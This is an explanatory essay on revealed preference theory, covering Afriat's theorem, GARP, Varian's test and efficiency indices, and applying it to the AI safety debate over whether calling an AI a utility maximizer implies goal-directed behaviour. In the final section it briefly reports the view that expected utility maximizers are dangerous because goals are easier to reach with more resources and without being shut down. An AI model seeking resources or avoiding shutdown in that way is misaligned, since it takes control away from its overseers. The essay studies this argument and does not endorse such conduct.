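# Afriat's theorem, revealed preference, and whether calling an AI a utility maximizer says anything

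## 1938 to 1982: when a finite record of choices fits a utility function

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. Economists usually express those preferences as a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. A utility function rationalizes a set of choices if each chosen option scores at least as high as everything else that was available. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem that identifies which finite lists of purchases a well-behaved utility function can rationalize. Hal Varian turned it into a practical test in 1982.

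Afriat's theorem matters to the dispute over whether calling an AI system a utility maximizer rules out any behavior. Economists had the same worry about shoppers much earlier, and for shoppers the question has an exact answer.

### Preference from purchases alone

In the 1870s, the founders of modern demand theory explained purchases by the pleasure that goods give. Nobody could observe that pleasure, and by the 1930s economists had reduced utility to a ranking of better and worse. Paul Samuelson, writing in the journal *Economica* in 1938, thought they had not gone far enough. He argued that once economists gave up utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behavior was circular, yet even the newest work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from purchases and putting conditions on them directly. In *The Road to Rationalization*, a history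 of consumer theory, Hands describes the original aim of this approach as getting rid of mental states such as preference and utility altogether. Hands also finds that economists never agreed on the empirical content of any version of the theory.

At purchase t, the prices are pₜ, one for each good, and the buyer chooses the bundle xₜ, a quantity of each good. At those prices, a bundle x costs pₜ·x, the sum of each good's price times its quantity. The budget is the set of all bundles that cost no more than the buyer's income, and the theory assumes that the buyer spends all of it.

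Suppose a buyer chooses among three goods three times, with an income of 2 each time. At prices (2,1,3), the buyer takes the bundle (1,0,0), which is one unit of good 1. At prices (3,2,1), the buyer takes (0,1,0), and at prices (1,3,2), the buyer takes (0,0,1). The table gives the cost of each bundle at each set of prices. Its last column is for a variant of the record discussed later.

| Prices | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) | (2,0,0) |
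|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ = (2,1,3) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| p₂ = (3,2,1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| p₃ = (1,3,2) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the buyer chose x when y was affordable. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is a condition on pairs of bundles. If x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, the buyer must never choose y when x is affordable. The record above satisfies this axiom. The buyer took good 1 when good 2 was affordable, but when the buyer took good 2, a unit of good 1 cost 3 and was unaffordable. The same holds for goods 2 and 3, and for goods 3 and 1.

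Yet the three choices together form a cycle, with good 1 revealed preferred to good 2, good 2 to good 3, and good 3 to good 1. No assignment of numbers can give each good a higher value than the next one in the cycle. According to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), Samuelson at first believed that the weak axiom was enough to recover a utility function. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker supplied the missing condition, the strong axiom, which extends the ban on reversals from pairs to chains of any length.

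With only two goods, a record with no conflicting pair has no longer cycle either, so an experimenter cannot tell a buyer who lacks settled comparisons from one whose comparisons are circular. *Ever Since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, used three-dimensional budgets for this reason. Majority voting can produce circular comparisons even when each voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose three members of a household vote, and one ranks the goods 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. Two of the three then favor good 1 over good 2, two favor 2 over 3, and two favor 3 over 1. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, proved a counterpart of Afriat's theorem for buyers whose comparisons can be circular. A record free of pairwise conflicts always fits a rule that scores bundles two at a time, but such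 a rule is much looser than a utility function.

### Why GARP replaced the earlier axioms

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed the observer knows what the buyer would choose at every price and income. But an experiment or a household survey yields only a finite list of purchases. Their axioms also leave no room for ties. Someone who likes apples and pears equally, and finds them at the same price, may buy apples on Monday and pears on Tuesday. Both axioms treat this as inconsistent, although a utility function that just counts pieces of fruit rationalizes it.

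The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the buyer never chose y when x cost strictly less. The fruit buyer's choices satisfy GARP because apples and pears cost the same on both days. The three-good record violates it, because good 1 is revealed preferred to good 3 through good 2, but the buyer chose good 3 at a price of 2 when good 1 cost 1. Varian gave the name GARP to the condition Afriat had called cyclical consistency.

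Without the word "strictly", this definition would exclude no record. A utility function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalize any set of choices, because each chosen bundle would score at least as high as the alternatives. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in their survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, conclude that utility maximization has no testable implications without some further restriction. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, mentions another such function, which gives 1 to every bundle the buyer chose and 0 to all others. The same construction fits any record, including the circular three-good one, because it is copied from the choices themselves.

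The usual remedy is to require local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has another bundle arbitrarily close to it with higher utility. Suppose the buyer chose x when y cost strictly less. Some bundle very near y has higher utility than y and is still within the budget. The utility of x is at least as high as that bundle's, so it is strictly higher than y's. The requirement excludes constant functions, which have no better bundle anywhere, and Reny's function of ones and zeros, which has none near most bundles. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) imposes the same condition in a much more abstract version of the problem. The claim that a buyer maximizes utility gets its content from this restriction on utility functions, together with a record of what else the buyer could have had.

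### Afriat's theorem

The theorem first circulated as a discussion paper, Afriat (1964), *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, and came out in the *International Economic Review* in February 1967. For a finite list of purchases at prices above zero, these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
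3. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one of each for every purchase and every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. A continuous, monotone and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases.

Monotone means that more of the goods is better. Concave means that a mixture of two bundles has a utility at least as high as the same mixture of their utilities. Economists use concavity to express a taste for variety and diminishing returns. The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand read uₜ as the utility of the bundle at purchase t and λₜ as the marginal utility of income, or how much utility a little more money would have added. On that reading, the inequalities hold because a concave function never rises above its tangent, and at the buyer's best point the slope of the tangent is λₜ times the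 prices.

A utility maximizer must satisfy GARP, and the proof is short. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, then y has no more utility than x. If the buyer also chose y when x cost strictly less, then y has strictly more utility than x, which is a contradiction. More surprisingly, GARP is the only restriction that utility maximization places on such a record, so if a buyer's purchases contain none of these cycles, they are consistent with utility maximization.

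At each purchase in the three-good record, one of the other two bundles would have cost 1 less than the buyer spent, so three of the Afriat inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁, u₃ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂ and u₁ − u₃ ≤ −λ₃. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is impossible because every λ is positive, so the inequalities have no solution.

Suppose the buyer instead takes two units of good 1 on the last occasion. This bundle, (2,0,0), costs 2 at prices (1,3,2) and would have cost 4 and 6 at the earlier prices. The new third bundle is revealed preferred to the first, and the first to the second, and these preferences form no cycle. GARP therefore holds, so by Afriat's theorem some utility function fits all three choices.

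Fostel and colleagues show how to build the utility function one purchase at a time. For each pair of purchases, let aₜₛ = pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ), which is how much more bundle s would have cost at t than the bundle the buyer chose. If aₜₛ is negative, bundle s was cheaper and the buyer passed it over.

| | bundle 1 | bundle 2 | bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| purchase 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| purchase 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
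| purchase 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If GARP holds, at least one row has no negative entry. If every row had one, we could keep stepping to a cheaper bundle until some bundle came up twice, which would form a cycle that GARP forbids. Here the row without a negative entry is purchase 2. Of the remaining two purchases, purchase 1 has no negative entry, and removing it leaves only purchase 3.

We then put the purchases back in reverse order, starting with purchase 3, which we arbitrarily give the values u₃ = 2 and λ₃ = 1. Purchase 1 must satisfy u₁ ≤ u₃ + λ₃a₃₁ = 2 − 1, so we can set u₁ = 1. Its multiplier must satisfy 2 ≤ 1 + 2λ₁, so λ₁ = 1 is large enough. When we add purchase 2, the inequality with purchase 1 requires u₂ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0 and the one with purchase 3 requires u₂ ≤ 2 + 1 = 3, so we can set u₂ = 0. Its multiplier must satisfy 1 ≤ λ₂ and 2 ≤ 4λ₂, so λ₂ = 1 is large enough. This gives u = (1,0,2)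 with every λ equal to 1. The argument works in general because we can always set a returning purchase's utility low enough, and its multiplier high enough, to satisfy the inequalities.

Ties are the exception, because raising the multiplier doesn't change an entry that is exactly zero. Fostel and colleagues note that Afriat's induction was correct only when no such zeros occur off the diagonal. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Varian in 1982 published correct proofs for the general case. Fostel and colleagues handled ties more simply, by adjusting the table before each step.

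What remains is to turn a handful of numbers into a utility function for every possible bundle. Afriat's construction is U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)}, the lowest of several straight-line functions, one for each purchase. In the example it comes to

U(x) = min{p₁·x − 1, p₂·x − 2, p₃·x}.

At (1,0,0) the three terms are 1, 1 and 1. At (0,1,0) they are 0, 0 and 3, and at (2,0,0) they are 3, 4 and 2. The three chosen bundles therefore have utilities of 1, 0 and 2, the same as the values of u. Any bundle the buyer could have afforded at the first prices has p₁·x no higher than 2, so its utility is no higher than 1, the utility of the chosen bundle. The same check works for the other two budgets, where the utility is at most 0 and 2 respectively.

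### What comes free, and what the record leaves open

The lowest of several rising straight lines is continuous, monotone and concave. The concavity comes from the construction, not from an assumption about the buyer, so no finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets can refute concavity on its own. For example, someone who likes beer and likes wine but dislikes having both on the same evening will, at fixed prices, buy all beer or all wine, so the purchases don't reveal the dislike. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such regions of taste are "shrouded in eternal darkness", a phrase that Polisson and Renou (2016) took up in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*. They explain that a finite ranking fixes the order of the utilities but not the gaps between them, so the gaps can be made to shrink fast enough on the way up for a concave function to pass through all the points. In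 their worked example, the utilities are 0, 1/2 and 3/4.

Concavity is no longer guaranteed when the price per unit depends on how much the buyer takes, or when there are infinitely many purchases. In the first case, budgets have curved edges, and a record may fit some preference without fitting any convex one (convexity is the counterpart of concavity for rankings). *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) gives a test for this case. For infinitely many purchases, Reny proved that GARP is still enough for a utility function, though sometimes only for one that is not concave. It follows that if a buyer's whole pattern of demand is inconsistent with utility maximization, some finite set of the buyer's choices violates GARP.

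Goods that come only in whole units cause a more practical difficulty. In *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, Polisson and Quah (2012) describe a buyer who takes (1,2) at prices (4,3) and (2,0) at prices (5,2), spending 10 both times. GARP fails because (2,0) would have cost only 8 at the first prices, and (1,2) only 9 at the second. But the money left over would not have bought another unit of either good, and a utility function that ranks the two bundles equal, and larger bundles higher, rationalizes both purchases. An experimenter who offers indivisible items can therefore record a violation even when the buyer is rational. Polisson and Quah show that this problem disappears if the buyer can spend the change on something divisible outside the experiment.

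The constructed utility function is also far from unique. For the record with (2,0,0), the values u = (1,0,3) with λ = (1,1,2) also solve the Afriat inequalities and give a different function, min{p₁·x − 1, p₂·x − 2, 2p₃·x − 1}. The original function assigns 3 to three units of good 1 and 4 to five units of good 2, while the alternative assigns them 5 and 4. Both functions fit every purchase, but they rank these two bundles in opposite order.

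Sometimes the record does not even rank the bundles that the buyer chose. Suppose a buyer faces the same three sets of prices and always spends the full budget of 2 on the cheapest good, choosing (0,2,0), then (0,0,2), then (2,0,0). Each bundle costs at least 4 at the other two sets of prices, so the buyer could never afford an alternative from the list, and the choices reveal no preference among the three. GARP therefore cannot fail, a weakness of the test that economists later learned to measure. Fostel and colleagues prove that in such a case the constructed utilities can rank the bundles in any order, so all six rankings of these three are possible. They warn against "imputing too much meaning" to the constructed function. A record that passes GARP supports the statement that some well-behaved utility function fits the purchases. It does not identify that function or give a reason to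 think that the buyer uses one.

### Varian's procedure

A direct search for violations would have to check every possible cycle, and the number of cycles grows exponentially with the length of the record. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), Varian avoided this search with a three-step method.

The first step is to make a table of direct comparisons, marking the cell for purchase t and bundle s if s, at the prices of purchase t, cost no more than the buyer spent. In the circular record, this marks 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, as well as each bundle over itself.

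Next, we fill in the chains, which is called taking the transitive closure. We take each bundle k in turn as a go-between, and whenever t has a mark over k and k has a mark over s, we mark t over s. With bundle 1 as the go-between, 3 over 1 and 1 over 2 give 3 over 2. Bundle 2 then adds 1 over 3, and bundle 3 adds 2 over 1, so every cell now has a mark.

The last step is to look for a strict reversal, where bundle t has a mark over bundle s but, at the prices of purchase s, cost strictly less than the buyer spent. Bundle 2 now has a mark over bundle 1, but at the first prices it cost 1 and the buyer spent 2, so this is a violation. The other two purchases each yield another.

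In the record with (2,0,0), the direct comparisons rank bundle 1 above bundle 2 and bundle 3 above bundle 1, and chaining them adds only bundle 3 above bundle 2. Bundle 2 was strictly cheaper than bundle 1 at the first purchase, and bundle 1 was strictly cheaper than bundle 3 at the third. The record passes because neither cheaper bundle ranks above the one the buyer chose instead.

The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases. The subjects of *Ever since Ellsberg* faced 50 budgets each, so testing one person takes about 125,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer. Diewert had earlier proposed solving the Afriat inequalities directly by linear programming. That is slower, but it also produces the utility numbers, while Varian's table shows only whether the record passes. A one-cent reversal in a hundred-dollar budget fails the test just as the three-good record does,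 even though the buyer in that record passed over something half as expensive at every purchase.

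## 1972 to 2026: how badly choices fail, and when passing means little

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that exact optimization "isn't a very interesting hypothesis", since hardly anyone achieves it. For most purposes, economists want to know whether a buyer comes close to optimizing. Afriat had already supplied a measure of closeness for firms in 1972 and for consumers in 1973.

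### Measuring a violation

Afriat's measure, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), shrinks the buyer's budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, a chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. At e = 1 this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, and eventually no violation remains. The CCEI is the largest e at which the record satisfies GARP.

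In the circular three-good record, the buyer spent 2 each time and passed over a bundle that cost 1. When e is above 0.5, that bundle costs less than the shrunken budget, so all three comparisons stand and GARP fails. At e = 0.5, the shrunken budget is exactly 1, so the bundle is no longer strictly cheaper and GARP holds. The CCEI is therefore 0.5. A buyer whose only fault is a one-cent reversal in a hundred-dollar budget has a CCEI of at least 0.9999.

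Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a different measure in 2011, the money pump index, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe in their survey. A money pump is a series of trades, each accepted by the agent, that leaves it with the same goods it started with but less money. At the third prices, our buyer paid 2 for good 3 when good 1 cost 1, so a trader could offer the buyer good 3 in exchange for good 1 and 1 unit of money. At the second prices, the trader offers good 2 for good 3 and another unit, and at the first prices, good 1 for good 2 and another unit. The buyer again holds good 1 but has lost 3 units. The index is this loss divided by the 6 units the buyer spent over the whole cycle, or 3/6 = 0.5. If a record has several cycles, the index is their average. The trades are hypothetical, because the record contains only purchases, and a real buyer might see what was happening and stop.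 A simpler measure, the Houtman-Maks index of 1985, is the size of the largest part of the record that satisfies GARP, here two purchases out of three.

The CCEI and the money pump index are both 0.5 here, but they often differ. Suppose good 1 had cost more at the third purchase and everything else had stayed the same.

| Price of good 1 at the third purchase | GARP | CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
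| 1 | fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.98 | fails | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 2 | fails | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2.02 | holds | 1 | 0 |

At a price of 1.98, the buyer still passes over something half as expensive at two of the three purchases. The CCEI is still close to 1, because breaking a cycle at its weakest link is enough to remove it. At a price of 2, the weakest link is an exact tie. GARP fails, but shrinking the budgets even slightly breaks the tie, so the CCEI is 1.

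*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique 2022) lists both problems and cites evidence that such ties are less rare than one might think. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using the index to evaluate and train AI systems, and proves that an experimenter can avoid the problem of ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. The money pump index is above zero whenever GARP fails, but a small price change can make it jump. In the table, it drops from a third to zero when one price rises by 0.02.

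### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Economists usually say that a buyer with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20 percent of their income. Varian (1990) used this language in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, where he applied the index to 38 long-term patients at a New York State hospital. The patients earned tokens and spent them on things like candy and cigarettes, while the experimenters halved and doubled prices over seven weeks. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP exactly, eight scored between 0.91 and 0.99, and one scored 0.81. Varian suggested 0.95 as a cutoff, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", since statisticians are used to 5 percent.

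Echenique objects to reading the CCEI as a measure of waste, because a buyer wastes money only if they could have reached some goal for less. The goal cannot be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. It also cannot be getting the same bundles for less, because the CCEI does not measure that saving. In Echenique's example, a buyer spends 1 on (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1) and 1 on (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The buyer's CCEI is 0.8, which would mean 20 percent waste, but buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35 percent.

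*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives the CCEI an exact meaning. If a buyer has a CCEI of 0.8, then under any well-behaved utility function, the buyer could have had the same utility for about 20 percent less on at least one purchase. Under at least one such function, no purchase allows a noticeably larger saving. The CCEI therefore measures waste on the worst single purchase, under the utility function most favorable to the buyer, rather than waste as a share of total income.

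Their reading also implies that purchases can be consistent even when swapping them would save money. Someone who buys (1,1) at prices (1,1) and (2,2) at prices (2,2) satisfies GARP, although exchanging the two purchases would cut the total bill from 10 to 8. For example, people who eat more at a festival, when food is expensive, are not being inconsistent.

Echenique recommends this wording too, but also objects to using the index to rank people. Suppose Alice and Bob each switch between two sets of tastes, one that puts 90 percent of the budget into the second good and one that puts 90 percent into the first. Alice switches for one purchase in ten, and Bob for every second purchase. At the prices in Echenique's example, both have a CCEI of 0.8, though Alice is far steadier.

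### When almost anything passes

A high score may also reflect the budgets more than the buyer. Suppose income doubles while prices stay the same. Any bundle that costs the whole second income was unaffordable the first time, so the first choice can never be revealed preferred to the second. Varian pointed out in 1982 that choices that spend the whole budget cannot violate GARP when budgets do not cross. Data from a growing economy can come close to this when incomes rise every year and relative prices hardly move.

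Even when budgets cross, GARP may rule out very little. Suppose a buyer with an income of 3 faces prices of (1,2) for two goods, and then (2,1). The budget lines cross at (1,1), and the buyer violates GARP only by taking less than one unit of the cheaper good both times. The buyer can take from 0 to 3 units of that good, so someone who picks a point on each line at random takes less than one unit a third of the time on each budget. That happens on both budgets a ninth of the time, so eight out of nine random choosers pass.

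The power of a consistency test is the chance that a chooser who is not maximizing anything will fail it. Stephen Bronars made random choice the standard benchmark in 1987, developing an idea that *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces to Gary Becker in 1962. For longer records, a computer simulates many random choosers on the same budgets and counts how many fail. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) points out that power varies across households in store data because each household faces its own budgets.

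When subjects pass, this may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes", as Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, put it. They correct for the difference with a measure of predictive success that builds on work by Reinhard Selten:

predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power)

The term in brackets is the pass rate of random choosers. If everyone passes the two-budget test above, predictive success is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If 60 percent of subjects pass a test that 5 percent of random choosers pass, predictive success is 0.55, which is much better evidence for the theory despite the lower pass rate.

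A test with high power against random choosers may still be poor at detecting other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique compares two experiments with three goods and an income of 1. In one, prices are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1). In the other, they are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (0.1, 1, 1). Relabeling the goods turns one experiment into the other, so random choosers fail both equally often. But a buyer who spends 98 percent of the budget on good 2 in the first round and 98 percent on good 3 in the second round has a CCEI of about 0.2 in the first experiment and passes the second experiment.

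### Simple rules and many goods

Some choosers pass every test, however powerful it is. For example, someone who always spends half the budget on each of two goods is maximizing the utility function U(x, y) = xy. The amounts spent on the two goods add up to the budget, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Dividing that product by the two prices, which are fixed, gives xy, so xy is also as large as possible. This person's choices can therefore never violate GARP.

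A program that always spends half its budget on each good would have a CCEI of 1 in every two-good experiment. It would buy exactly what a person would buy after thinking carefully about how to maximize the product of the two quantities, so no budget experiment could tell them apart. High power lets an experimenter reject random choice as an explanation, but not a simple rule like this one.

Adding goods makes the test even easier for random choosers to pass. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share who pass approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying. In one illustration with two budgets, adding a third good raises the share from 82 to 95 percent. In their simulations, which model price variation on grocery shopping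 in Denver, more than 90 percent of random choosers pass with ten purchases once there are nine goods, and 95 percent pass with fifty purchases once there are twenty.

This happens because random spending over many goods averages out, much as a long run of coin tosses comes close to half heads. A random bundle therefore costs about as much at other prices as a bundle with equal spending on every good. Equal spending is the half-and-half rule extended to more goods, and it always passes.

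Stronger assumptions about the utility function can restore much of the test's ability to reject random choices. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96 percent of random choosers satisfy GARP. If we also assume that the goods form six groups of four and that total utility is the sum of the groups' utilities, only about 0.5 percent pass.

### A ranking is not yet expected utility

Maximizing expected utility is also a stricter condition than GARP. GARP tests only whether some ranking of bundles fits the choices. An expected utility maximizer also attaches a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each payoff, and picks the option with the highest average utility.

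Suppose an investor can buy securities that pay 1 if it rains tomorrow and others that pay 1 if it is sunny. When rain securities cost 2 and sun securities cost 1, the investor buys two for rain and one for sun, spending 5. When both cost 1, the investor buys one for rain and five for sun, spending 6. The second portfolio would have cost 7 at the first prices, more than the 5 the investor spent, so GARP holds.

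But if each extra unit of money is worth no more than the one before, no fixed beliefs explain both purchases. The investor first bought more rain than sun when rain cost twice as much, which makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as sun. The investor then bought less rain than sun when the two cost the same, which makes sense only if rain is no more likely than sun.

In 2015 Echenique and Saito found the exact condition for a finite record to fit subjective expected utility, in which the probabilities are the agent's own and unknown to the observer. Andrews presents it as a test for AI systems. The analyst pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones, so that each state and each purchase appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller. For each pair, they divide the price of the larger payoff's security by the price of the smaller one's, then multiply the ratios. The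 matching cancels the unknown probabilities and the marginal utilities of income. The product must be at most 1, because an extra unit is worth no more where the payoff is already larger. If every such product is at most 1, some set of probabilities and some concave utility function fit the whole record. For the investor, the rain payoffs of 2 and 1 give a price ratio of 2/1, and the sun payoffs of 5 and 1 give 1/1. The product is 2, so the record fails.

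### Choices that are not purchases

In 1966, Marcel Richter proved a counterpart of Afriat's theorem that applies to menus of any kind. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013) sets the two theorems side by side. Richter's condition requires that if an option x is revealed preferred to y, an agent willing to choose y from a menu that also contains x must be willing to choose x from that menu too.

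Richter assumes that the observer sees every option the agent would accept from each menu. Usually we see only the one it picked. In that case any choices fit the theory, just as any purchases do, unless we restrict the utility function. For purchases, it is enough to assume that more is better. Job offers or possible replies to a question have no such built-in order, so the analyst has to supply one.

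With ordinary budgets, it makes no difference whether we assume that more of any one good is an improvement or only that more of every good is. Cosaert and Demuynck (2013), in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, show that the two assumptions lead to different tests when the menus are finite lists of bundles. For example, a child who wants one juice box with each sandwich may choose one of each when the menu also offers one sandwich with two juice boxes. That choice contradicts the first, stronger assumption but fits the second, weaker one. In two experiments with children, the weaker assumption had the higher predictive success.

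A test on menus also needs the same options to appear on more than one menu. Someone who picks tea over coffee, the bus over the train and a red scarf over a blue one cannot have been inconsistent, because no option was on two menus. Picking tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea is a cycle, provided that the tea on the first menu and the tea on the third are the same option. If the analyst counts "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was juice" as different options, the cycle disappears, and any other cycle could be removed in the same way.

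## 2018 to 2026: the dispute over whether "it maximizes utility" says anything about an AI

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published the essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which answered a common argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. His reply was much like splitting tea into two options, and it started a dispute that is still going on.

### The coherence argument and Shah's answer

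A coherence argument tries to show that an agent that does not act as an expected utility maximizer will do worse by its own standards. The agent might fall for a money pump, for example. More generally, it follows a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation.

The argument continues that a machine much smarter than us would notice and fix any such failure that we could notice, so to us it should look like an expected utility maximizer. This claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, words it as "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". Many researchers consider expected utility maximizers dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down.

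Shah accepts that such a machine would look like an expected utility maximizer, but points out that everything else does too. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it takes after every possible universe-history. A universe-history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, as opposed to the state of the world at one moment. For a history h and an action a, let

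U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets 1 at every step and any other policy gets less, so the agent maximizes U. U fits because it is defined from the agent's behavior, just as Reny's function of ones and zeros is defined from shoppers' behavior.

The construction needs a small change if an action can end the process. A robot whose policy is to switch itself off at the third step gets only 3 points. By staying on, it would lose the third point but could collect another at every later step. Someone who co-wrote an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this problem out to Shah. Giving no points after the first departure from the policy fixes it.

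Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a fixed list of randomly generated actions. Each maximizes its own version of U and nobody can exploit it, yet none of them seems to want anything.

One might object that this leaves the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the standard foundation of expected utility, with no content. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms acts as an expected utility maximizer. Shah replies that most of the axioms concern probabilities. When the result of every action is certain, they require little more than that the agent's preferences form an ordering, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

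Shah later described the theorem as a way to summarize choices compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but if an agent's preferences are consistent, a single ranking of the ten outcomes determines its choice in every pair. The function U doesn't shorten the description in this way, because it needs an entry for every action after every history, and the policy already contains that information.

Shah concludes only that if all we know about an agent is that it maximizes some expected utility function, we cannot infer that it is goal-directed. He leaves that term informal, but it means roughly that the agent acts to bring about certain outcomes. He does not conclude that AI is safe or that goal-directed AI is unlikely. He answers "I wholeheartedly agree" to the objection that nobody would ever build a twitching superintelligence, and he has since written that people will probably build goal-directed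 systems. But these predictions rest on facts about people and their methods, which do not follow from coherence. He also expects an agent that explicitly stores and maximizes a utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

### Why whole histories cannot conflict

Revealed preference theory shows why U always fits. A cycle needs options that appear on more than one menu, and whole histories never do.

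Described by their histories, the choices in the circular three-good record look like this:

| Purchase | Chosen | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good 1 | good 2 |
| 2 | good 1, then good 2 | good 1, then good 3 |
| 3 | good 1, then good 2, then good 3 | good 1, then good 2, then good 1 |

The table contains six different options, and each appears once. A utility function that assigns 1 to the options in the middle column and 0 to those in the last column ranks every choice strictly above its alternative. Such a function exists for a record of any length, because histories only get longer and so no menu repeats. This is the extreme case of budgets that do not cross, where a consistency test has no power.

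If we decide in advance that only the good itself counts, there are three options instead of six, each appears on two menus, and the cycle returns. By Afriat's theorem, no locally non-satiated utility function fits. The claim that this buyer maximizes utility is therefore false if utility depends only on the good, although it is trivially true if utility can depend on the whole history. For an AI system, too, the claim can fail only if we specify which differences between histories don't matter and the remaining options recur. We have to specify those differences before looking at the choices, because afterwards we can always find one that removes the cycle.

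Ignoring too many differences causes the opposite mistake. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to travel home. If only the traveler's location and bank balance count, the airline has run a money pump. But the traveler wanted a holiday, and that preference is about what happens over a period of time. Shah similarly argues that utility functions over snapshots of the world cannot capture everything we care about.

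The philosopher James Dreier had already described the problem in a paper that Shah later recommended as a more thorough version of his own essay. Dreier notes that someone who chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X has not shown circular preferences, because the Y in the first choice and the Y in the second are available at different times and may differ in other ways. If people can always draw such distinctions, the axioms of decision theory exclude no behavior. Dreier proposes asking people whether they drew them. Someone who says the timing made no difference has been inconsistent, but the evidence for this includes their answer as well as their choices.

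### Fixing the outcomes

One critic called Shah's slogan, "all behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization", badly misleading, because in practice we often know what counts as a resource or an outcome. Even an *E. coli* bacterium looking for food has to use limited energy well, the critic argued, so coherence theorems yield falsifiable claims about it. The critic added that we can often find out what a system would do in situations that did not arise.

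Shah conceded that expected utility maximization is not vacuous once we know such counterfactual behavior. He also agreed that the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system. He was criticizing the abstract argument, which assumes only that an AI is intelligent and so gives us no counterfactual behavior to examine.

The concession needs a qualification. U already fits the action the agent would take after every possible history, including those that never happen, so more choices help only if they put the same options on new menus. For instance, we could ask what the buyer would take if only goods 1 and 3 were on offer, and count good 1 as the same option as before.

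*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) fixes the options in this way. It assumes that the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and that the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Wentworth proves that, under these assumptions, some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value.

If a robot can reach any room in a house from any other but always stays where it is, any utility function over rooms that fits its behavior must give them all the same value. When it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could have gone to the hall, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. It also stays in the hall when it starts there, so the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms. Shah's twitching robot is in this position if twitching never takes it anywhere.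 It maximizes a utility function over histories, but only a constant one over where it ends up.

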